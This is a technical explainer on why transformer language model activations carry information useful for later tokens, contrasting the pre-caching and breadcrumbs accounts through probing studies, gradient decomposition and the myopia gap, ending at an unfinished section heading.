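# Pre-caching and Breadcrumbs: Why Language Model Activations Carry Information for Later Tokens

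## The question and the concepts it needs

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. A token is a word, a fragment of a word or a punctuation mark. Most large language models are transformers. At each token, a transformer computes long lists of numbers that it uses to predict the next one, and these numbers often carry information relevant to later tokens that the model has not yet produced. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, named two possible explanations. On the pre-caching account, training led the network to compute certain things early because they help with later predictions. On the breadcrumbs account, the early computation serves the current prediction and happens to help later ones too. Understanding why both are plausible requires knowing how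 a transformer moves information along a text and what it is scored on during training.

### How a transformer processes text

Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, use the sentence "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" as an example of words that depend on one another at a distance. The verb must be plural because "keys" is plural, even though the singular noun "cabinet" comes right before it. We will suppose that each word in the sentence is one token.

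A transformer runs one computation per token. Jurafsky and Martin picture these computations as side-by-side columns. Each column starts with a vector (a list of numbers) that encodes the token and its position in the text. The vector then passes up through a stack of layers, from 12 to 96 or more, and each layer adds something to it. The vector at a given token position and layer is called a hidden state, or activation. The smallest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model used in several of the relevant experiments, has 12 layers and 768 numbers in each hidden state.

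A layer has two working parts. One is a feedforward network, which transforms the hidden state of a single column without looking at any other. The other is attention, and attention is the only place inside the network where information crosses from one column to another. It works through three vectors that the layer computes from each hidden state. The query of a column expresses what that column is looking for, the key expresses what a column has to offer, and the value is the content that it passes on. For the column at position $i$, the layer compares its query $q_i$ with the key $k_j$ of every column $j$ up to and including $i$, turns the resulting scores into weights that add up to 1, and sums the values with those weights:

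$$\alpha_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right), \qquad \mathrm{head}_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j .$$

Here $d_k$ is the dimension of the key vectors, and softmax turns arbitrary scores into positive weights that sum to 1. A layer runs many such attention heads in parallel, each with its own matrices. In the example, if a head's query at "cabinet" matches its key at "keys", the head can copy the information "plural subject" into the column at "cabinet", where the network needs it to predict "are". After the last layer, another matrix and softmax turn the final hidden state into a probability for each token in the vocabulary.

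Three features of this design matter for everything that follows.

The sum runs only over $j \le i$, so a column never receives information from columns to its right. When a new token arrives, the earlier columns stay unchanged, so programs that generate text store the old keys and values instead of recomputing them.

Attention at a given layer can also read only what earlier columns have computed before that layer. If the column for "keys" takes ten layers to compute a result, the column for "cabinet" can use it only from the eleventh layer on. Every column has the same fixed number of layers, so a long calculation may not fit in the column that needs the answer. Preparation could be useful because an earlier column can do the first half and the later column can continue from there.

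The weights, the adjustable numbers in all these matrices, differ from layer to layer but are the same at every position. The columns at "keys" and "cabinet" therefore apply the same computation to different inputs. When training changes the weights to improve the computation at one position, it also changes the computation at the others.

### What the training scores, and the puzzle

Training uses text that already exists, so the correct next token is known at every position. The loss at position $i$ measures how little probability the network gave to that token:

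$$\ell_i = -\log p(x_{i+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_i).$$

If the network gave the correct token a probability of 0.5, the loss at that position is about 0.69; if it gave 0.01, the loss is about 4.6. The training loss is the average of these losses across all positions. Backpropagation then works backward from the training loss through every operation that contributed to it and calculates, for each weight, how the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. Together, these rates of change are the gradient. The training program moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats the process on many more batches of text.

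The own loss of the column at "keys" depends only on the probability it gave to the next word, "to". It doesn't measure whether the column's hidden states help four words later. Yet later columns do use what earlier columns computed, and researchers have also found that tokens beyond the next one are partly predictable from a single hidden state, which is known as look-ahead. These findings need explaining because, as Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) remark in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, one could reasonably expect a hidden state to contain only what is relevant to the immediate next token. How does a column whose own loss depends only on the next word come to compute information that is useful for later ones?

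Losses at later positions also reach a column, so the premise of the puzzle is slightly off. The loss at "cabinet" depends on the values that attention fetched from "keys", so backpropagation runs from that loss through attention into the computation at "keys". janus (2023) made this point early, in *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, arguing that the objective looks short-sighted but the architecture causes training to optimize each column for accuracy over the whole rest of the sequence as well. *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (Monea, Godey and colleagues, 2026) describes two roles for each hidden state, which is part of the prediction of the next token and also supplies the keys and values that every later position reads.

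So losses at later tokens could train earlier columns to prepare information for them. It is still unclear how much of the useful information in those columns came from this training, since much of it might have been there anyway.

### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

Wu and colleagues define pre-caching as the model "deliberately" computing and storing features that will probably be useful at later positions, whether or not they help with the current prediction. Here and below, a feature is a direction in the hidden state whose value tracks some property of the text or task. Pre-caching is like a cook starting stock for the third course while frying the first, because there would not be time to make it later.

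Breadcrumbs, in the same paper, is the case in which the features that most benefit the present prediction are also the most useful later. The present computation "unintentionally" leaves a trace that later columns use. The same cook boils water only to cook pasta, but the cloudy water left in the pot is also ideal for the sauce.

The plural at "keys" is a plausible breadcrumb. A verb often directly follows a plural noun ("The keys are"), so the column at "keys" needs the noun's number for its own prediction, and the column at "cabinet" can then use the result. Pre-caching could occur in a text that gives two large numbers, then says "their product, as the reader may care to check, is", and then states the result. Predicting the words "may care to check" takes no arithmetic, so a network that worked on the multiplication in those columns would be using them for a token several places later.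 janus expected a trained model to behave in about this way, devoting most of its capacity to the future where the next token is easy and working on a hard problem "in the back of its head" until the answer is due.

That expectation introduces a possible tradeoff between preparing for later tokens and making the current prediction, but the tradeoff should not be part of the definition of pre-caching. A hidden state has a fixed size and a column has a fixed number of layers, so if both are fully in use, preparation must take capacity away from the current prediction. Monea and colleagues start from the hypothesis that the two roles compete in this way, and Langford, Godey and colleagues (2026), in *Almost Free State Prediction Separation*, also describe two competing burdens. In a large network with easy text, however, preparation might not measurably worsen the current prediction. It would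 still be pre-caching, because the later losses would still be the reason for it. Wu and colleagues therefore measure the benefit of preparation separately from how much it worsens the current prediction.

Their definition of breadcrumbs is also strict in requiring that the best features for the current token be the same as the best features for later tokens. Real cases will mostly fall somewhere short of that. A feature can help a little with the current token and a great deal ten tokens later, in which case both kinds of loss will have pushed the weights toward it. Wu and colleagues stress that whether a transformer pre-caches or relies on breadcrumbs depends on the combination of architecture and data, so the same architecture may pre-cache heavily on one kind of text and hardly at all on another.

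The two explanations don't cover every case, because the model uses the same weights at every position. Suppose a feature is useful at the end of a sentence but not in the middle. The weights trained to compute it at the end also run in the middle, and may compute it there even if it helps predict neither the next token nor later ones. Rofin and colleagues call this circuit sharing and count it as a third origin of features, alongside pre-caching and learning from the immediate next-token loss.

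### What "deliberate" means

Wu and colleagues put "deliberately" and "unintentionally" in quotation marks, and the marks should stay. They call a computation deliberate if training produced it because it lowered the loss at later positions. The word describes how the weights arose and does not imply that the model has an aim, represents its own future or decides to prepare. A potato plant stores starch underground and lives on it the following spring. Selection favoured plants that did so, which fully explains the starch without any foresight by the plant. Gradient descent explains a pre-cached feature in roughly the same way.

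The distinction therefore concerns a feature's training history as much as its mechanism. Two networks could have the same feature at the same position, and later columns could use it in the same way, even if losses at later positions produced it in one network and the immediate loss produced it in the other. Rofin and colleagues contrast a teleological view, which explains a feature by its role in the finished network, with a developmental view, which explains it by the part of the gradient that produced it. Pre-caching is a developmental notion, and an experimenter can test for it by blocking the gradient from later positions during training and observing what the network then fails to learn.

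Pre-caching here concerns the contents of hidden states. It does not include choosing words now to make later text easier to predict, which ordinary pre-training does not reward. When a trained model generates text, each token it produces becomes part of its input and so influences what it later has to predict. During pre-training, however, the next token comes from the existing text whatever the model predicted, so, as janus points out, there is no incentive to steer the text. janus adds that this argument weakens once models train on text that models wrote.

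### Information about the future and information useful in the future

The phrase "information for later tokens" can mean two things. A hidden state can contain information *about* later outputs, such as a forecast that the word "orange" is coming. It can also contain information *useful to* later computation, such as an intermediate result or a summary of what the text has established so far. Wu and colleagues introduce their question with findings of the first kind, which show that later tokens are predictable from present hidden states, and then frame both of their definitions in terms of the second. This shift is natural, but Rofin and colleagues treat pre-caching and look-ahead as separate phenomena.

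Information can be useful later without being a forecast. janus gives the example of a model that reads "The Eiffel Tower" and immediately retrieves the tower's location, although the next token is almost certainly "is". The location will matter if it comes up later in the text, but retrieving it is not a prediction that it will. Board games are a clearer example. In a transcript of moves, some pieces on the board have no effect on which moves are legal next, so a perfect predictor of the next move could ignore them. Rofin and colleagues call such a feature next-token-useless, meaning that some optimal predictor of the immediate next token does without it. The same pieces may determine which moves are legal a few moves later, but keeping track of them only means recording what has already happened.

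Conversely, a hidden state can contain a forecast that no later column uses. The hidden state after "The capital of France is" makes "Paris" likely, so someone inspecting it could also predict that a full stop will probably come next. But once "Paris" is in the text, the column at "Paris" can compute the full stop prediction without using information from the previous column.

A single feature can both predict a later word and help later computation. In "She peeled an orange", the choice between "a" and "an" depends on the word that follows, so the column at "peeled" predicts better if it already represents "orange" as likely. The column at "an" may then use that information too. This doesn't require pre-caching, because the model can learn the forecast just because it improves the very next prediction. janus makes the general point with chess, where finding the best move now involves working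 out the replies to it. Other features neither predict later words nor help later computation. For example, a network may carry a surface property of the text that has no bearing on how it continues, simply because its shared weights compute that property at every position.

Successfully predicting later words from a hidden state is therefore weak evidence about why the state contains that information, and a network could pre-cache a great deal even if its hidden states were of little use for predicting later words.

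## What probes find about later tokens

A probe is a small model, usually linear, that a researcher trains to read some property from the hidden states of a larger model, whose own weights stay fixed. To measure look-ahead, the researcher gives the probe the hidden state $h_i$ at position $i$ and trains it to name the token $k$ places later:

$$p(x_{i+k} \mid h_i) = \mathrm{softmax}(W h_i + b).$$

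The probe learns only the matrix $W$ and the vector $b$. At $k = 1$ it only has to reproduce the prediction the model is about to make, so look-ahead begins at $k = 2$. (Some papers count from zero, but all distances here count from one.) A probe can score well by predicting common tokens such as commas and "the", so its accuracy means little without a baseline that has no access to the hidden state.

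### The first measurements

Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Future Lens*, asked how much of a model's next few tokens they could recover from a single hidden state. They used GPT-J-6B, an open model with 28 layers, and text from the Pile, which it was trained on. Two of their four methods were linear probes. One mapped the hidden state directly to a token. The other mapped it to the model's final-layer hidden state a few tokens later, which the model's output matrix then converted into a token.

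The remaining methods copied a hidden state from one prompt into another. GPT-J continues "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New York City". Pal and colleagues copied the hidden state at "in" over the one at the end of an unrelated prompt, like "Tell me something about", and let the model continue. If it produced "New York City", the copied state must have contained information about those words. They tried this with four generic handwritten prompts, and then with a learned prompt made of ten artificial vectors, which they trained separately for each layer to bring out the information.

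The best accuracies in *Future Lens* appear below, as the percentage of cases in which the decoded token matched GPT-J's own top prediction.

| Method | 1 token ahead | 2 ahead | 3 ahead | 4 ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe to token | 85.7 | 27.5 | 19.4 | 14.7 |
| Linear probe to later hidden state | 98.0 | 29.2 | 19.0 | 15.8 |
| Transplant, fixed prompt | 97.0 | 20.8 | 30.0 | 36.5 |
| Transplant, learned prompt | 97.0 | 48.4 | 43.7 | 46.9 |

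For the second token, a bigram baseline, which uses only counts of adjacent tokens, reached 20.1%. The linear probes beat this baseline by seven to nine percentage points, and the learned prompt more than doubled its score.

The figures in the bottom two rows hardly fall, or even rise, with distance, but this is probably an artefact of the test. When Pal and colleagues tested the transplants on the fourth token, they also fed the model the three tokens in between, and three tokens of real text often make the next one much easier to predict. The linear probes received only the hidden state, and their accuracy roughly halved between the second token and the fourth. All the figures are also somewhat inflated, because Pal and colleagues sampled only places where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly.

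Look-ahead depended heavily on how predictable the text was. The learned prompt recovered the second token 26% of the time where GPT-J gave its next token a probability below 30%, and 95% of the time where that probability was above 90%. Fixed phrases like "New York City" don't fully explain the look-ahead, since accuracy on the second token was 44% for names of several tokens, slightly lower than for the sample as a whole. The learned prompt worked best on the middle layers, whereas accuracy on the immediate next token peaked at the last layer. Information in the middle layers is early enough for later columns to read it and process it further, although the experiment didn't test whether they do.

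### How far look-ahead extends in ordinary text

Even in newer and larger models, linear probes can still predict only a short distance ahead in ordinary text. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) had three open models (Qwen3-32B, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.1-70B) continue 1,200 passages from the Pile, choosing the most likely token at each step. They trained a separate linear probe for each layer and distance and counted a prediction as correct if the right token was among the probe's top five. Accuracy fell steadily with distance. By the eighth token, no probe at any layer of the three models did better than a baseline that used only the frequency of each token.

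Some of this decline may be due to the probes' limited training data. With vocabularies of 128,000 to 262,000 tokens and hidden states of 5,000 to 8,000 numbers, each probe had roughly 0.8 to 1.4 billion weights. Judging by the size of the validation set, the 1,000 training passages supplied only about 100,000 examples. Probes trained on more data might detect some information about the eighth token that these missed.

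The difficulty of finding the trace is still informative, because each model always chose its most likely token, so the text up to a given position fully determined the eighth token after it. But working that token out normally takes seven further steps of generation, and nothing forces a network to do this work early or to keep the result in one place. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) explains why the result may be spread out, using the idea of a belief state, a summary of the past that is as good for predicting the entire future as the past itself. Next-token training does not guarantee that a transformer's hidden states become belief states, because attention can always look up earlier tokens again when they matter, so a probe that reads one column will miss whatever the network leaves in the others.

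Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, found a similarly short range in chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. They tested two models on 12 tasks, from common-sense questions to competition mathematics. One was Qwen3-32B as released. The other was a smaller Qwen2.5 model that they had trained further on the same tasks by reinforcement learning, so that its performance would give a rough upper limit. Their probe was more flexible than a linear one because it compressed the hidden state to 256 numbers, applied a nonlinear function, expanded the result and passed it through the model's own output matrix.

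Even with the specially trained model, top-five accuracy was above 50% only for the next two tokens, the first of which the model was already about to write. Accuracy declined for later tokens, most clearly on tasks that depend on factual knowledge and understanding of meaning. The unmodified Qwen3-32B had much lower accuracy on every task.

Hidden states may still contain information about text more than a few tokens away, which a probe for one exact position could easily miss. For example, if a model is about to write a paragraph on Mayan architecture, "temple" becomes more likely to appear somewhere in the paragraph, but the eighth word is still most likely to be something like "the" or "of".

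In *Parascopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) tried to reconstruct a model's next paragraph using only its hidden states at the preceding paragraph break. They had Llama-3.2-3B write texts of several paragraphs and saved the hidden states from all layers at these breaks. In one method, they transplanted the states into an otherwise empty prompt and let the model write. In the other, a linear map turned the states into a vector that a separate text decoder could expand into a paragraph. They scored each reconstruction's similarity to the real paragraph using the cosine between the two text embeddings. The transplant averaged 0.43 and the linear map 0.55. For comparison, the model scored 0.20 from the empty prompt without a transplant, 0.50 when given the first five tokens of the real paragraph, and 0.82 when it generated the paragraph again from the whole preceding text.

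The hidden states at the break therefore carried about as much information as five tokens of the coming paragraph, and most of it concerned the paragraph's subject. A language model acting as judge placed 76% of the linear map's reconstructions in at least a related field, but found that only 3% shared details with some supporting facts. For the transplants, the figures were 43% and 15%. Decoding an outline of the entire text from the state after the prompt worked poorly except for the general subject. Recovering the subject is less impressive than it seems, because the prompts contained a title and a vague list of topics to cover. A summary of what the model had already read would therefore contain some of the subject matter of the coming text.

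Pochinkov and colleagues also tested when information about the next paragraph becomes available. They repeated the transplant in Gemma-2-9B from positions before, at and after the paragraph break, using 20 pairs of paragraphs on unrelated topics. Text generated from states before the break had an average similarity of 0.12 to the second topic. This rose to 0.48 at the break and 0.65 after it. The topic became easy to decode just when the model needed it to predict the first word of the new paragraph, as the breadcrumbs account would predict. However, the measurement would look the same if the model were also preparing the rest of the paragraph at that point.

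### Structured tasks

Look-ahead extends further when the text follows strict patterns. Xu and colleagues found this on Parity, where the model decides whether a digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a sequence, and on Cycle, where it decides whether two points in a graph lie on the same loop. The reasoning text for these tasks is formulaic, so many later tokens are easy to predict from the pattern alone.

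The same chains of thought contained almost no sign of the final answer until the model had counted the last digit. Xu and colleagues trained another probe to predict the final answer and applied it to Parity after each digit that the model counted. With one digit left to count, the probe gave the right answer a probability of 0.51, about chance, for both the specially trained model and Qwen3-32B. After the last digit, the probability rose to 0.97 for the specially trained model and 0.94 for Qwen3-32B. Every digit was in the prompt from the start, so the models could in principle have worked out the answer much earlier. The low early probabilities were probably not due only to a weak probe, because both models also did little better than chance when they had to answer without writing out their reasoning. Long look-ahead on Parity therefore seems to come more from the regular wording of the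 text than from working on the problem in advance.

Probes can also predict further ahead when the text rhymes. At the line break of a couplet, Ma and Rui's probes predicted the rhyming word, which was eight tokens away on average, far better than they predicted the token eight positions ahead in ordinary text.

Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, took a different approach because they were concerned that a trained probe adds knowledge of its own. They measured mutual information, which is how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

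$$I(A;B) = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\,\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}.$$

Hidden states have too many dimensions for a direct estimate, so Ustaomeroglu and colleagues trained a separate network to compress all the prompt's hidden states, from every layer but the last, into a single code from a fixed list. They did the same with the final hidden state behind each generated token, and counted how often each pair of codes occurred together. Because the prompt's code covers all its columns, this method can detect information that a probe on one column would miss. But the size of the result depends on the compression, so only comparisons within one task are meaningful.

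Ustaomeroglu and colleagues trained small transformers on two artificial tasks. In one, the model continued sentences from an invented grammar with mostly local rules. Mutual information was highest for the next token and had dropped to about a fifth of that level by the eleventh. In the other, the prompt listed the connections in a graph in random order, and the model had to write a path of four or six points from a fixed start to a fixed goal. Here the information did not fade steadily. On four-point paths, the prompt's hidden states contained more information about the second intermediate point than about the first. The researchers suggest that the model may work backwards from the goal, but also that the connections may leave less uncertainty about the later point. The list of connections restricts the possible points before any search begins, so hidden states that only recorded the prompt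 would still contain some information about later steps of the path.

On the path task, they also found information about paths the model did not take. Each graph had two correct paths and a decoy, which shared no intermediate points. In models with ordinary next-token training, the prompt's hidden states shared 7.6 times as much information with the unused correct path as with the decoy for four-point paths, and 1.45 times as much for six-point paths. Since the model never wrote the unused path, this information was not a forecast of its output.

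Half of the models were trained to predict several upcoming tokens at once, through separate output heads. This directly rewards information about later tokens, but it had only a small effect on the horizon. Mutual information faded slightly more slowly on the grammar task and was slightly more even along the six-point paths, and Ustaomeroglu and colleagues report no consistent difference overall. The training did raise accuracy on the six-point paths, from 60% to 85%. Either next-token training already produces most of the relevant information, or the codes are too coarse to show what multi-token training adds.

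### Why accuracy does not identify the cause

Suppose a model trains on two kinds of letters. Those that open with "Dear Sir" close with "Yours faithfully", and those that open with "Hi Tom" close with "Cheers". A researcher trains a probe on the hidden state at "Sir" or "Tom", and the probe correctly predicts the closing, two hundred tokens later, 95% of the time. At least three different networks could produce this result.

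- **A correlation in the text.** The column at "Sir" contains information about the word "Sir" because that is its input. The probe has learned which closing goes with which greeting, while the network makes no connection between them until it reaches the end of the letter and looks back.
- **A by-product.** The network computes how formal the letter is because this helps it predict the next punctuation mark, a comma after "Sir" and often an exclamation mark after "Tom". Formality also happens to predict the closing.
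- **A rewarded preparation.** The network can predict the punctuation perfectly well without computing formality. It computes formality at the greeting because doing so reduced the loss at the closing during training.

A baseline that uses only the greeting word would reveal the correlation, but no baseline of this kind can distinguish the by-product from the preparation. A probe learns from pairs of hidden states and later tokens, so its accuracy depends only on which states occur with which tokens. If both networks represent formality by the same numbers in the same places, any probe, however powerful, will score the same on both. Mutual information has the same limitation because it also depends only on which states and tokens occur together.

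Such correlations occur in practice. Xu and colleagues also trained probes to predict a chain of thought's total length from its first few tokens. The probes worked well on Parity, where the length of a solution is roughly proportional to the length of the input, which the model has already read. Their success therefore need not mean that the model had planned its reasoning from the start. The probes predicted poorly on Cycle, where the length depends on the route between two points.

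A probe can also predict a later word accurately when the model needs that word for its current prediction, as it does when choosing between "a" and "an". In *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026), a probe at the position where the model chooses the article ranked the word after the article among its top five predictions about 90% of the time, far more often than for comparable random tokens. Losses at later positions may have contributed to this forecast alongside the loss on the article, but we can't tell from the probe's accuracy whether they did.

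Transplanting a hidden state reveals more than probing it, because it can show that the network's own later computation is able to use the information. GPT-J, for example, wrote "New York City" after receiving a state from another prompt. But both pre-caching and breadcrumbs would produce this result, since later columns use breadcrumbs too. Strong look-ahead is not evidence of pre-caching either. Rofin and colleagues found that the features in Gemma 2 shaped most by losses at later tokens tended to contribute less to look-ahead than other features. To find out why the network in the letter example computes formality at the greeting, one would have to retrain it while blocking the gradient from the closing.

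## How the training signal divides between present and later predictions

To retrain a network without the gradient from later positions, an experimenter must first separate that part of the gradient from the rest. This is hard because the loss at every position changes the same weights. Wu and colleagues separate it by assuming, in their derivation, that each position has its own copy of the weights.

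### The gradient as a triangle

Let $\theta_i$ be the copy that the column at position $i$ uses. Attention reads only leftwards, so the loss at position $j$ depends on the copies at positions 1 to $j$ and on no others. The total loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \ell_j(\theta_1, \dots, \theta_j),$$

which differs from the average used in training only by the constant factor $n$. In the real network all the copies equal a single $\theta$, and a small change to $\theta$ changes all of them at once. By the chain rule, the effect of that change is the sum of the effects of changing each copy separately:

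$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{j=i}^{n} \nabla_{\theta_i} \ell_j \,\Big|_{\theta_1 = \dots = \theta_n = \theta}.$$

Each term gives the change in the loss at position $j$ if only the computation at position $i$ changed. For three positions the terms form a triangle:

| | Loss at position 1 | Loss at position 2 | Loss at position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights at position 1 | $\nabla_{\theta_1}\ell_1$ | $\nabla_{\theta_1}\ell_2$ | $\nabla_{\theta_1}\ell_3$ |
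| Weights at position 2 | 0 | $\nabla_{\theta_2}\ell_2$ | $\nabla_{\theta_2}\ell_3$ |
| Weights at position 3 | 0 | 0 | $\nabla_{\theta_3}\ell_3$ |

The terms on the diagonal adjust each column for its own prediction. The terms above it are the future gradient, which Wu and colleagues identify as the training signal that encourages pre-caching. A sequence of 64 tokens, the length they mostly use, has 64 terms on the diagonal and 2,016 above it. These counts are a poor guide to the relative strength of the two groups, since many of the 2,016 terms may be close to zero.

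The signal in the top right corner can take more than one route. Column 3 may read column 1 directly, or it may read column 2, which has read column 1 at a lower layer. The full term is the sum of all such routes, so removing it requires blocking the gradient wherever one column reads another. This leaves the forward pass unchanged. The column at "cabinet" still reads "plural subject" from the column at "keys", but training no longer adjusts the computation at "keys" to make that easier.

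The boundary between columns can be drawn in different places. Wu and colleagues treat the matrices that turn an earlier hidden state into a key and a value as part of the column that reads it, so the loss at "cabinet" can still teach the network what to extract from the hidden state at "keys", although it cannot change that hidden state. Rofin and colleagues describe a version of myopic training that blocks the gradient one step later, after the network has computed the keys and values. Taken literally, this also prevents the network from learning what to extract, except through each column's attention to itself. This version is more restrictive, so its loss gap isn't directly comparable with the gap from the other version.

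### Myopic solutions, the gap and the local bonus

A network is myopic, in the sense of Wu and colleagues, if each column is as good as it can be at its own prediction, given what the earlier columns happen to supply. With separate weights this is easy to write down:

$$\tilde{\theta}_i \in \arg\min_{\theta_i}\; \ell_i(\tilde{\theta}_1, \dots, \tilde{\theta}_{i-1}, \theta_i) \quad \text{for every } i,$$

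where $\arg\min$ denotes the weights that give the lowest loss. One can find such a solution from left to right. Find the best weights for column 1's own prediction and freeze them, then do the same for column 2, and so on.

Real transformers share their weights, so nobody can freeze column 1 before training column 2. Nor would it work simply to minimise $\ell_i(\theta, \dots, \theta)$, because changing $\theta$ there also changes the earlier columns, and the minimum would reward them for preparing. Wu and colleagues instead hold the weights that produce the past fixed at $\tilde{\theta}$ and vary only the weights of the present column:

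$$\tilde{\theta} \in \arg\min_{\theta}\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i(\tilde{\theta}, \dots, \tilde{\theta}, \theta).$$

The same $\tilde{\theta}$ appears on both sides, so a network is myopic if no other weights would make the present predictions better on average when the network's own hidden states are used as the past.

The myopia gap is the loss of the best myopic solution minus the lowest loss that the architecture can reach at all:

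$$\text{gap} = \min_{\tilde{\theta}\ \text{myopic}} \mathcal{L}(\tilde{\theta}, \dots, \tilde{\theta}) \;-\; \min_{\theta}\, \mathcal{L}(\theta, \dots, \theta) \;\ge\; 0.$$

It cannot be negative, since the myopic solutions are among the candidates in the second minimum. Wu and colleagues state the breadcrumbs hypothesis as the claim that this gap is small. The gap belongs to an architecture and a kind of text. For a particular trained network $\theta^*$ they define the local myopia bonus:

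$$\hat{c}(\theta^*) = \max_{\theta}\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big[ \ell_i(\theta^*, \dots, \theta^*) - \ell_i(\theta^*, \dots, \theta^*, \theta) \Big] \;\ge\; 0.$$

Here $\theta^*$ is always used for the earlier positions, and the bonus is how much a new set of weights could improve the current predictions alone. The bonus is zero exactly when $\theta^*$ is myopic.

### A toy example

A made-up example with two positions shows how these quantities are related. Suppose column 1 has a fixed capacity, of which a share $a$ is used for its own prediction and the rest to prepare information for column 2. Let the loss be $(1-a)^2$ at position 1 and $0.5a^2$ at position 2.

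Ordinary training minimises the sum of the present and later losses. Their derivatives with respect to $a$ are $-2(1-a)$ and $a$, which cancel at $a = 2/3$. Without the future gradient, only $-2(1-a)$ remains, and training moves $a$ to 1.

| | Share $a$ | Loss now | Loss later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint optimum | 0.667 | 0.111 | 0.222 | 0.333 |
| Myopic solution | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

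The gap is $0.5 - 0.333 = 0.167$. Going from the joint optimum to the myopic solution lowers the loss at position 1 by 0.111 and raises the loss at position 2 by 0.278. Wu and colleagues call the first change the myopia bonus ($-0.111$) and the second the myopia malus ($+0.278$), and the two add up to the gap. The local myopia bonus of the jointly optimal network is also 0.111 here, but it is positive because its definition subtracts in the other order.

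For longer sequences with separate weights, the split is calculated one column at a time from the left. The procedure fixes column 1 at its myopic weights, lets all the later columns adapt as well as they can, and records the change in column 1's own loss separately from the change in the later losses. It then does the same for each remaining column in turn. The changes in each column's own loss add up to the bonus, and the changes in later losses add up to the malus. In a real transformer, every step would require a full training run, so Wu and colleagues estimate the local bonus instead.

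If the later loss is $0.5(1-a)^2$, both losses are lowest at $a = 1$. In this pure breadcrumbs case, the computation that helps position 1 most also helps position 2 most, so the gap is zero and cutting the future gradient does not change the best value of $a$.

A small gap can also arise when preparation greatly improves the later prediction but harms the present one almost as much. Let the present loss be $1-a$ and the later loss $1.05a$. The total is $1 + 0.05a$, which is lowest at $a = 0$, where column 1 devotes its entire capacity to preparation. The myopic solution is still $a = 1$. Compared with it, full preparation raises the present loss by 1.00 and lowers the later loss by 1.05, so the total falls only from 1.05 to 1.00. An experimenter who compared only the totals would see almost no sign of this trade. Measuring the local myopia bonus of the network with the lowest loss, which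 is 1.00, would reveal it. Wu and colleagues make the general point that a small gap doesn't imply a small bonus and malus.

The local bonus also fails to detect preparation that doesn't worsen the present prediction. If a network prepares a great deal but uses only capacity it would otherwise leave idle, its local bonus is zero, so the two numbers need to be read together. Measured results range from a gap of about 0.1 units of loss in a small GPT-2 to a near-total failure of myopic networks on a task that Wu and colleagues designed to require preparation.

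### When cutting the gradient finds a myopic solution

It seems natural that training on the diagonal terms alone should lead to a myopic network. With shared weights it isn't automatic. Write $f(\tilde{\theta}, \theta) = \sum_i \ell_i(\tilde{\theta}, \dots, \tilde{\theta}, \theta)$, where the first argument produces the past and the second makes the present predictions. Each step of myopic descent follows the gradient in the second argument only and then copies the new weights into both:

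$$\theta^{(t+1)} = \theta^{(t)} - \eta\, \nabla_{\theta} f(\tilde{\theta}, \theta)\Big|_{\tilde{\theta} = \theta = \theta^{(t)}},$$

with $\eta$ the step size. The copying changes the past to which the present was adapting, so the target moves at every step.

Wu and colleagues prove that, for some step size, the procedure converges to a myopic solution if $f$ meets three conditions. It must be smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most a fixed multiple of the distance moved. It must be strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards by at least some minimum amount in every direction. And it must be forward-biased, which roughly means that the model depends more on the weights of the present column than on those of past columns. Formally, if $H$ denotes the matrices of second derivatives, $H_{\theta\theta} + H_{\tilde{\theta}\theta}$ must be positive definite wherever the two arguments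 are equal, and the ratio of its largest to its smallest eigenvalue must stay below a fixed bound.

To illustrate the third condition, suppose the weights are a single number, and the best present weight is always 1 plus half the past weight. If training starts at 0 and moves to the best value at each step, it goes through 1, 1.5 and 1.75 and settles at 2, which is the best response to itself. If the best present weight is instead 1 plus one and a half times the past weight, the sequence runs 1, 2.5, 4.75 and never settles, because each change in the weight shifts the best value by more than the change itself. Wu and colleagues consider forward bias plausible for transformers, since the past affects the present only through attention, whereas the present column also has its feedforward layers. The condition is unnecessary when the columns have separate weights. Column 1 depends on no other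 column, so it settles first, and column 2 then adapts to a fixed past.

Real networks are not strongly convex in their weights. A strongly convex function has exactly one minimum, but swapping two neurons in a feedforward layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, changes the weights without changing the predictions, so the loss can have more than one minimum. The theorem also covers plain gradient descent, while the experiments use AdamW, which rescales each step. The theorem is best taken as a reason to expect myopic training to roughly optimize the computation at each position for the present prediction alone. An experiment compares the losses that two training runs reached, and either run may have stopped short of the best network of its kind.

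Because the minimum isn't unique, the measured gap can also be larger than the defined one. If column 1 predicts its next token perfectly with half its capacity, every use of the other half is equally good for the present prediction, including the use that would help column 2 most. That use is therefore a myopic solution, and the defined gap is zero because the definition takes the best myopic solution. But myopic training may not find it, because nothing on the diagonal favours one use of the spare capacity over another. In such cases the measured gap is arguably the better guide, since only the later losses would have put the spare capacity to use.

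### Direct, pre-cached and shared gradients

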